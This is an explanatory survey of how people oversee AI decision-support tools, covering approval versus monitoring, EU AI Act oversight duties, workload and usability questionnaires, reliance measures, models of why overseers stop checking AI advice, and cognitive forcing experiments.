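# Usability, cognitive load and behavioural adaptation in human oversight of AI decision-support tools

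## What overseers do, and how effort, usability and reliance are measured

Human oversight of AI decision support is the work of checking a machine's recommendations and stepping in when they are wrong. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use software that recommends a diagnosis, a credit decision or a shortlist of applicants, and have a person handle each recommendation. Researchers in human-computer interaction and human-factors engineering, a field that developed around cockpits and control rooms, study how much effort this checking takes, whether a better screen design can reduce that effort, and how people's checking changes after they have used the same system for months.

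*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the simple case of a head scan in an emergency department. An AI tool analyses the CT images for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the highlights, reads the images and decides, with little time, whether the patient needs treatment. Missing a bleed delays the diagnosis, while acting on a false alarm may put the patient through an unnecessary procedure.

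The tool is an *advisory AI system*, which recommends a judgement or an action that a person may accept, change or reject. The clinician is the *overseer*, whose job includes noticing wrong recommendations and acting on them. *Cognitive load* is the mental effort this takes relative to what the clinician has available, which is less at the end of a night shift than at the start. Human-factors papers mostly use the term *mental workload* instead. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) traces workload to engineers' measurements of what a task demanded of pilots, and cognitive load theory to research on how learning materials tax a student's working memory. Designers still borrow that theory's distinction between intrinsic load (the difficulty of the scan itself) and extraneous load (the difficulty that a clumsy display adds). *Usability* is how effectively, efficiently and agreeably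 people can use the tool.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the AI's advice, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong. *Automation bias* is using a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. The last two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A clinician who studies the images carefully and still follows a false highlight has overrelied, but not out of automation bias. If a clinician accepts the tool's output without opening the images and the tool happens to be right, that is automation bias without overreliance.

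Designers have two main ways of influencing this behaviour. An *explanation display* shows, beside a recommendation, why the system made it or how certain the system is. An *added reasoning step* is anything the interface makes a person do or wait for before accepting advice, such as recording a diagnosis before the highlights appear. Many papers call this cognitive forcing. Human-factors researchers also use *transparency* to mean how far a display shows an automated system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes.

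People also change as they use these features. *Behavioural adaptation* is a lasting change in how a person works that comes from continued use of a system. For example, a radiologist may gradually stop searching the regions that the tool leaves unmarked. *Habituation* is narrower and means that a person responds less to a prompt or display as it repeats. A feature that helps people catch errors in a short experiment may therefore help less once they find it tiring, dislike it or no longer notice it. Whether this happens is the main uncertainty in this field, and much of the evidence comes from short experiments.

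### Approving each output, or watching with the power to step in

Oversight can mean approving a system's outputs or monitoring them. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws this distinction in an outline included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar. In approval, with a "human in the loop", nothing happens until the person accepts the output. In monitoring, with a "human on the loop", the system's decisions take effect unless the person intervenes, and the person may watch every output or only a sample. Overseeing the CT tool is approval, since the tool does nothing to the patient by itself. Supervising a fleet of driverless cars is monitoring.

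Approval takes effort on every case, so the total grows with the caseload, and an overseer who is short of time can save effort by approving faster. Monitoring takes little effort per case but requires attention through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Lapses in monitoring also leave no record, unlike careless approvals, which leave a signed decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its September 2025 guidance, *TechDispatch #2/2025*, treats a decision as in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool's rating. The EDPS advises any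 organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were running on its own, and to organise the oversight accordingly.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from slower oversight of the whole system. In their hospital example, the slower work is done by a senior radiologist, who audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer, who watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. Effort and reliance matter most in real-time correction, where one person faces one recommendation after another.

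Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three standards of "effective" oversight, from least to most demanding. Handover requires the person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, reliably enough that person and system together do better than either would separately. An organisation that has not chosen among these standards will have trouble judging whether its oversight works, because an overseer can be good at spotting errors and still worsen the overall result by overturning too many correct recommendations.

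### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve it.

*Causal power* means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. The overseer has only a pseudo-option if the stop button does not work or if everyone in the office ignores objections. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment services, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

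*Epistemic access* means having sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The clinician in the CT case needs the images themselves, the skill to read them and some idea of when the tool tends to fail.

*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep would have the same effect. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone.

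*Fitting intentions* means an overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review while working under performance targets that rewarded volume.

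Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They keep the definition loose on purpose. How much knowledge or power is sufficient depends on the setting, and effectiveness comes in degrees, with no set threshold for how much is enough. The four conditions are therefore useful for identifying what an oversight arrangement lacks, but much less useful for certifying that it is good.

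Effort can affect all four. Sterz and colleagues expect exhaustion to weaken epistemic access, self-control and intentions. They expect time pressure to weaken epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when an override is available for only a split second. Accountability may help or harm, because a person who has to explain decisions may check more carefully, or may stop overriding the system to avoid filing a report each time. They also worry that a judge who sees a high risk score first will tend to notice the evidence that fits it, so they suggest holding back the output until the person has formed a view. They draw all these expectations from the psychological literature, and some have more experimental support than others.

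The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, which it explains as being able to override the system when appropriate. This is hard to tell apart from causal power, and the change leaves attention and fatigue off the list. The EDPS addresses them elsewhere in the same guidance, where it advises organisations to arrange duties so that operators do not suffer cognitive overload.

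### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal duty. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of these systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider may build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

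The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decline to use the system, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

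Article 14 places these duties on the organisations, and none directly on the overseer. The European Commission's *Article 26* text adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of the four conditions, the law covers epistemic access and causal power well, but self-control only thinly. Awareness of automation bias is the only item in Article 14 about the overseer's state of mind, and a tired clinician can be fully aware of the bias and still give in to it. The article does not limit cases per hour or mention workload.

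As of December 2026, article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so designers still have little guidance on what "effectively overseen" means in measurable terms.

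The 2025 guidance from the EDPS fills part of the gap, though the EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation. It advises organisations to give operators enough time for review, which depends on the decision, but gives no specific figure. An operator can quickly confirm that a picture labelled as a person driving is labelled correctly, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The EDPS also notes that organisations usually buy these systems to make decisions faster, which puts pressure on review time.

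### Measuring effort and usability

The standard measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A higher number means more load on every scale. The performance scale confuses people because it runs from good to poor, so a person who did well has to give a low number.

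There are two ways of turning six ratings into one score. In the original, weighted version the person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. Each scale's weight *w* is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. With *r* for the ratings:

$$\text{weighted TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{raw TLX} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i$$

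Suppose the clinician rates a session of scan reading at 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 70 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 60 for effort and 50 for frustration. The raw score is 300 ÷ 6 = 50. If the clinician's choices give mental demand a weight of 5, temporal demand 4, effort 3, frustration 2, performance 1 and physical demand 0, the weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports a similar gap, with a weighted score of 65.29 and a raw score of 51.81 from the same ratings of a chart-reading task. Only seven people supplied those ratings, so the exact figures mean little, but a difference between a weighted score in one paper and a raw score in another may come from the scoring method rather than the workload.

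Most researchers now skip the weights and use the raw version. Kuo and colleagues describe this as common practice, because the pairings take time and their benefit is unclear. Twenty years on, Hart reviewed 29 comparisons and found the raw version sometimes more sensitive than the original, sometimes less and sometimes equally so. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo prefer to keep the weights because they show where an individual's load comes from. In their small sample, the full procedure took a median of 156 seconds and the raw version 81, and median frustration with the questionnaire itself was 70 for the full procedure and 40 for the raw version. Researchers who want to ask overseers about their effort after every few cases, to see how it changes over a shift, have a good reason to prefer the raw version.

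No universal threshold separates a bearable workload score from an excessive one, however the score is computed, and researchers mostly compare the same people across two versions of a task. The six scales also tend to rise and fall together, so a difference on "frustration" alone is somewhat suspect. People fill in the questionnaire after the task, giving one score for the whole session. A clinician who read the first twenty scans closely and barely checked the next forty may report a moderate load, which would not accurately describe either part of the session.

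Kuo and colleagues explain that other measures of effort also have problems. Completion times and error rates can hide effort, because people may work much harder to keep their errors low. Researchers can add a second task, such as responding to a tone, and treat slower responses as a sign of load, but the second task itself adds load. Measuring pupil size, heart activity or brain signals requires special equipment, and researchers disagree on which signal to trust. Kuo and colleagues instead have AI agents simulate a task and forecast the scores people would give. The forecasts came closest to human ratings when the agent took on a persona and actually performed the task. However, agents and people responded to different sources of load, so such forecasts may not reliably show what tires an overseer.

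For usability the usual instrument is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in the 1980s. Users mark ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system is easy to use, and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, for example that it is needlessly complex. The scorer subtracts 1 from each answer to an odd-numbered statement, subtracts each answer to an even-numbered statement from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5:

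$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{\text{odd}}(x_i - 1) + \sum_{\text{even}}(5 - x_i)\right]$$

Scores range from 0 to 100. A clinician who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one earns 3 of the 4 possible points on each of the ten, for a score of 75. One who answers 5 to every statement scores 50, because the two halves cancel out. The score is not a percentage, and none of the statements is about noticing the system's mistakes. A tool that never indicates uncertainty and lets users click straight through could well score higher than one that makes them stop and think.

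### Measuring reliance

Experimenters measure reliance by comparing up to three things on each case: the person's initial decision, the AI's recommendation and the person's final decision. In a hypothetical example, two clinicians each decide whether 100 head scans show a bleed, using an AI tool that is right on 90 of them. Without help, each clinician would be right on 80: 74 of the 90 scans where the tool is right and 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. Clinician A then accepts every recommendation. Clinician B considers each disagreement and switches to the tool's answer on 12 of the 16 where the tool is right and 3 of the 6 where it is wrong.

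| Measure | How to compute it | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct final decisions ÷ all cases | 90/100 | 89/100 |
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 100/100 | 93/100 |
| Switch fraction | changes of decision after seeing the advice ÷ all cases | 22/100 | 15/100 |
| Overreliance | wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations | 10/10 | 7/10 |
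| Under-reliance | right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations | 0/90 | 4/90 |
| Relative AI reliance | changes to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right | 16/16 | 12/16 |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong | 0/6 | 3/6 |

A accepts everything and scores 90% without catching any of the ten errors, while B catches three and scores 89%. Experimenters nevertheless report accuracy more often than any other measure, in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Agreement and switching fractions measure how often people follow the advice, but not whether the advice was good. Some researchers count switches only among the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which would give A 22 out of 22 and B 15 out of 22. Readers therefore need to check the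 denominator before comparing two papers.

Overreliance comes closer to measuring what oversight is for, but as B's row shows, it also counts errors that the advice did not cause. Of the seven wrong recommendations that B "followed", four matched mistakes B had already made alone. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two relative measures in 2023 to deal with this by counting only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. This makes the sample smaller. B's self-reliance is based on six scans, so one decision more or less would change it by 17 percentage points.

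These measures only work if some of the advice is wrong, so experimenters deliberately include incorrect suggestions. The EDPS cites an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, even among experienced radiologists. Averaging accuracy over all the images would have made this drop harder to see.

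When the answer is a number, such as a probability or a price, researchers often use *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A clinician who estimates a 20% chance of a bleed, sees the tool's estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the clinician stayed at 20% and 1 if they adopted the tool's figure. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. A weight of 1 is excellent when the tool is right but harmful when it is wrong, so this measure also needs to be calculated separately for correct and incorrect advice.

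Most of these numbers depend on knowing whether someone switched, so the experimenter must record a first decision before showing the advice. Deciding first is an added reasoning step of the kind that designers hope will reduce overreliance. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used such a procedure, so their supposedly neutral baseline already includes that step. A clinician who sees scan and highlight together, as happens with many real tools, may rely on the tool more than the participants in these studies did. The studies also differ from real use in that 20 of the 22 recruited novices, mainly lay users and crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis add that most of the measures treat each interaction separately, and that few studies look at how reliance develops over time.

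Effort and reliance scores also have to be interpreted together. Suppose A and B fill in the NASA-TLX and the SUS at the end of the day. A, who accepted everything, reports little mental demand and finds the tool pleasant. B reports much more effort and likes the tool less. A hospital with only these questionnaires and the accuracy figures would conclude that A was better supported. But A's low workload score could come either from a display that made errors obvious or from not looking for them, and the questionnaire can't distinguish the two. Counting the errors caught would distinguish them, but the hospital can do that only if someone has established, independently of A and B, which recommendations were wrong.

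## What theory predicts about effort and repeated use

Clinician A, who accepted all 100 of the tool's recommendations, may not have been paying attention, or may have decided that looking for errors was not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a strategic choice of this second kind rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. In their cost-benefit account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a case against what they stand to gain, often without noticing. For example, people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss.

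### When a check is worth making

The account can be put as one inequality. A person checks a recommendation when

$$q \times L \times d > c$$

Here *q* is the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is the loss from a missed error, *d* is the chance that checking would find the error, and *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a "verification surplus" of this form for a worker who can hand tasks to an AI. In that version, the loss is the worker's own, which may be smaller than the employer's.

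If *L* = 100, *d* = 0.6 and *c* = 3, a check is worth 60*q*, so checking stops once *q* falls below 3/60, or 5%. The numbers are illustrative, so the 5% matters less than how the stopping point moves when one of them changes.

Suppose the overseer learns after every case whether the tool was right. Someone with no idea of the error rate might regard every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* correct recommendations in a row, that person should put the chance that the next one is wrong at

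$$q = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) uses a more general rule, in which perceived reliability is a weighted average of what people were told about the AI and what they have seen of it. This rule gives the same result if the overseer initially expects 50% reliability and gives that expectation the weight of two observed cases. After 18 correct recommendations, *q* is exactly 5% and checking just breaks even. After the 19th, *q* is 4.8% and the overseer stops checking.

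| Display | Effort *c* | Break-even *q* | Checking stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that makes checking easier | 1 | 1.7% | 59 correct recommendations |
| No explanation | 3 | 5% | 19 |
| Explanation that makes checking harder | 6 | 10% | 9 |

With the easier explanation, people check for longer but still eventually stop. In an experiment with 30 cases, they would still be checking at the end, so the explanation would look like a lasting fix. In a hospital, they might reach the 59th case and stop checking within days.

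These stopping points assume a beginner who expects the tool to be wrong half the time. If the vendor states an error rate of 10% and the overseer gives that figure the weight of ten observed cases, the overseer stops checking after 11 recommendations. One error among the first 19 recommendations raises *q* to 2/(*n* + 2) and prolongs checking until the 39th. Overseers also stop sooner when they feel less of the loss themselves. If a missed bleed costs the hospital 100 but the clinician feels only 40 of it, the clinician stops after 7.

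Added reasoning steps can lower the *c* in the inequality. A clinician who must record a diagnosis before seeing the advice has already done most of the work of checking, so the remaining *c* is only the effort of comparing two answers. Clinicians might then keep checking even when *q* is very low. Trattner similarly assumes that people will always check when they cannot answer a task without checking, provided they answer in earnest. But a tired clinician may enter a token diagnosis to save effort, in which case the cost-benefit choice applies to the added step instead.

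### How less checking means less learning

The example above assumed that the overseer learns every outcome. Often the only evidence comes from the overseer's own checks, which in this example miss four errors in ten. A check that finds no error is therefore weaker evidence than a recommendation known to be right. An overseer who treats the two as equivalent still stops checking after 19 cases, although *q* should then be 7.9% and a check would be worth 4.8, well above the effort of 3 it requires. An overseer who reasoned correctly would keep checking until the 32nd case.

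Bad luck can make the mistake permanent. If the tool is wrong on 10% of cases, an overseer who catches 60% of its errors has a 31% chance of finding none in the first 19 cases. Someone who then stops checking gets no evidence that would correct the belief. In research on learning from experience, the opposite error is called the hot stove effect, in which people avoid whatever once disappointed them and so never discover that their impression was too harsh. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the result to people who merely sample less after a bad impression. By the same logic, an overseer who merely checks less will keep an overly favourable view of an AI for longer than an overly harsh one.

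Skill may decline too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. In the inequality, lost skill lowers *d* and probably raises *c*. Halving *d* to 0.3 has the same effect as doubling the effort, and checking stops after 9 cases instead of 19.

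### What happens when the AI improves

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person checks rather than whether they check. In one example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error in an AI draft, if there is one. Repairing the error takes ten minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking saves time on average as long as the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A worker who knows the AI's true error rate keeps looking until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, whether it started at 20% or 2%. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster, but a draft that passes the check is just as likely to contain an error until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked.

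Misjudging the AI's error rate wastes time, and underestimating it wastes more than overestimating it. With the same figures, and an AI that errs often enough for both workers to keep checking, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the effects of missed errors are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo also calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. The uniform-prior overseer would stop after 117. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so for people these remain predictions.

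The stake needed to keep someone checking rises as *q* falls. With *d* = 0.6 and *c* = 3, *L* must exceed 500 when the AI errs once in a hundred cases and 5,000 when it errs once in a thousand. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Bastani and Cachon that also finds more reliable AI can make human vigilance harder to motivate.

The change can be abrupt. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in how well workers can verify the AI's work may lead them to switch from checking it to accepting it outright, even if they are fully rational and know how good the AI is. In their model, limits on time or attention make this worse because some workers who would rather do the task themselves no longer can. These workers are poor at checking, so they give the task to the AI and accept the result.

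### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory rather than from a choice. The cost-benefit account includes both intrinsic and extraneous load in *c*, but the difference is crucial in cognitive load theory because working memory used on the display is unavailable for reading the scan. Two displays might raise the NASA-TLX mental demand score equally, one because clinicians compare more regions of the image and the other because they keep searching for the legend. Only the first display should help them catch errors.

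Trattner adopts this principle and proposes a test. One group does a task that requires checking the evidence, a second does a task that takes just as long but can be completed by copying the AI's answer, and a third does an ordinary copying task. If effort alone were useful, the first two groups should both later judge better without the AI than the third. Trattner predicts that only the first group will.

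Cognitive load theory gives more reason for optimism about repeated use than the cost-benefit account in one respect, because practice makes the task less demanding and leaves an experienced reader of scans more capacity for checking. But practice also makes explanations less useful. Researchers in this tradition have found that guidance which helps beginners can burden experts, who must read it and reconcile it with what they already know (the "expertise reversal effect"). An explanation display could therefore become a hindrance even if people still trust it and pay attention to it. This suggests letting people switch explanations off as they gain experience.

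### Attention instead of choice

*Complacency* is the human-factors term for monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as missing a bleed that the tool did not mark, and errors of commission, such as treating a bleed that is not there.

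Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A pure cost-benefit account does not easily explain this, because under that account telling people that the tool errs should raise *q* and make them check more. The attentional account also allows for a failure that the inequality leaves out, in which a clinician decides to check, opens the images and looks at the right region, but still does not take in what is there.

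The order of a system's errors may matter as well as their number. Operators tend to become more complacent when a system's reliability is constant than when it varies, but the formula 1/(*n* + 2) and similar formulas depend only on how many recommendations were right and wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulation, built on a simple neural network, that reproduces the effect of variable reliability and the recovery from complacency when the system returns control to the operator from time to time.

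### The belief update gate

The worked example assumes that every correct recommendation lowers *q* a little. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) checked whether people's reported beliefs change this way. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on ten grammar, ten travel-planning and ten image questions. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

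On average, people changed their ratings about half as much as Bayesian updating would require (a slope of 0.494, where 1 is full updating). However, 67.3% of the ratings did not change at all, and among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to full updating. Biswas and colleagues therefore consider whether a rating changes separately from how much it changes. People were more likely to change a rating when the outcome was further from what they expected.

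In the worked example, an 11th correct recommendation lowers *q* from 8.3% to 7.7%, a change that few people would bother to record on a slider. An error on that recommendation would instead raise *q* to 15.4%. If beliefs change the way reports do, an overseer's opinion might stay the same through a long run of successes and then shift abruptly after one surprising failure.

It is uncertain whether an unchanged rating means an unchanged belief, because it could also come from rounding, boredom or a change too small to report. The 0.949 is also partly a result of selecting the ratings that moved. Biswas and colleagues therefore present the gate as a pattern in the measurements and do not claim to have found a mental switch. Still, the participants who never moved their rating had room to improve. Their ratings started and ended an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy,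 while the other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

| Account | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Checking declines as people come to believe the AI is reliable, and a larger reward for catching errors restores it, even late in a session |
| Cognitive load | Rewards change little on hard cases, but a simpler layout of the same information helps people find errors |
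| Attentional | People who intend to check, and who look at the right evidence, still miss errors when a second task competes for their attention |
| Belief update gate | A person's stated belief stays flat over many cases and then jumps after a surprising outcome, with checking changing at the same time |

The cost-benefit account is hard to refute because almost any result can be attributed to *c*, the effort of checking. For example, a simpler layout lowers *c*, and a competing task raises it. Experimenters could measure *d* separately by requiring people to check every case and counting the errors they find. If a competing task reduces that count even though everyone is checking, the choice of whether to check cannot be the whole explanation.

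Sudden changes in checking can also have more than one explanation. Huang and colleagues' rational worker may stop checking abruptly, but only when a slowly changing belief or skill crosses a threshold, which could happen after a long, uneventful run of correct advice. With a belief update gate, the jump would follow a surprise. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a case-by-case record of each person's beliefs and checks, because averaging over many people turns both patterns into the same smooth curve.

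People's descriptions of their own behaviour support more than one account. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, broadly as the cost-benefit account predicts. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One noticed when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviews will miss some of these lapses, because people cannot report the ones they never noticed.

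Belief matters most to the theory's predictions about repeated use, but experiments have tested it least. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested effort and stakes with maze puzzles, but withheld feedback in the main trials so that people's opinion of the AI would not change. Withholding feedback is normal in this field. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions in which only six told participants how their decisions had turned out. People who get such feedback can adjust their reliance within a few rounds, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). The paper adds that such feedback may be rare in everyday use, where outcomes often arrive late and people mostly ask about things they do not already know.

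## Experiments that add a reasoning step before or after the AI's advice

In theory, an added reasoning step makes it easier to check the AI's advice, unless people give a token answer to get past the step. Experiments have found some cases of easier checking and some of token answers, along with side effects the theory did not predict.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors interrupt hasty judgements with checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a rule that they must explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied these "cognitive forcing functions" to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study each recommendation and its explanation, and instead follow the advice according to their general impression of the AI's competence, which is quick and often good enough. A better explanation does little for someone who isn't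 reading it, so the designer has to interrupt this habit when the person is making the decision.

### How the steps work

Applied to the CT tool, the main designs would look like this:

| Step | What happens on each scan | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The clinician records a diagnosis, sees the tool's answer and may then change the diagnosis | The advice cannot colour the first reading, and a disagreement attracts attention |
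| Advice on request | The highlights stay hidden until the clinician clicks to see them | People may read advice more carefully if they asked for it |
| Enforced wait | The highlights appear after a delay, such as 30 seconds | The clinician has time to form a view |
| Questions or reasons | The clinician sees the advice and must answer a question about it before accepting | The question directs attention to the basis of the advice |
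| Access unlocked by engagement | The highlights appear once software detects that the clinician has entered a reading with some support for it | The delay lasts until the person has done some work |

People can get through some of these steps without thinking. They may look at their phone during a wait, or click for the advice straight away when it is available on request. Those who must decide first at least have to give an answer, though it may be a guess. Unlocking the advice only after people engage is meant to prevent this, but it works only where software can distinguish real work from filler.

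### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to remove and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with figures for carbohydrates saved and similarity of flavour. On a quarter of the meals, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and recommended removing the wrong ingredient.

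Some participants worked without the AI. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion at once, and one of them also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation, but one made people decide first, one made them click for the advice, and one made them wait 30 seconds behind a message that the AI was processing the image. Each person used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The analysis covers 199 people and excludes another 49 who mostly chose ingredients that were not on the plate. It therefore leaves out the least attentive workers, who would be of interest for oversight.

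| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The steps reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

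The steps also did not improve accuracy overall. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised the total by almost 5 points, but it rose by 1. The averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the steps improved error detection without producing synergy. If people behaved the same way with a better AI that was wrong on only 5% of cases, the steps would lower their overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. The steps could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

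The paper is best known for a negative link between liking a design and performing well with it. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). They liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. The negative link comes mainly from correlations showing that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between acceptability and performance. The correlations could also arise with any design, because people who notice the AI's mistakes will both reject its wrong advice and think less of it.

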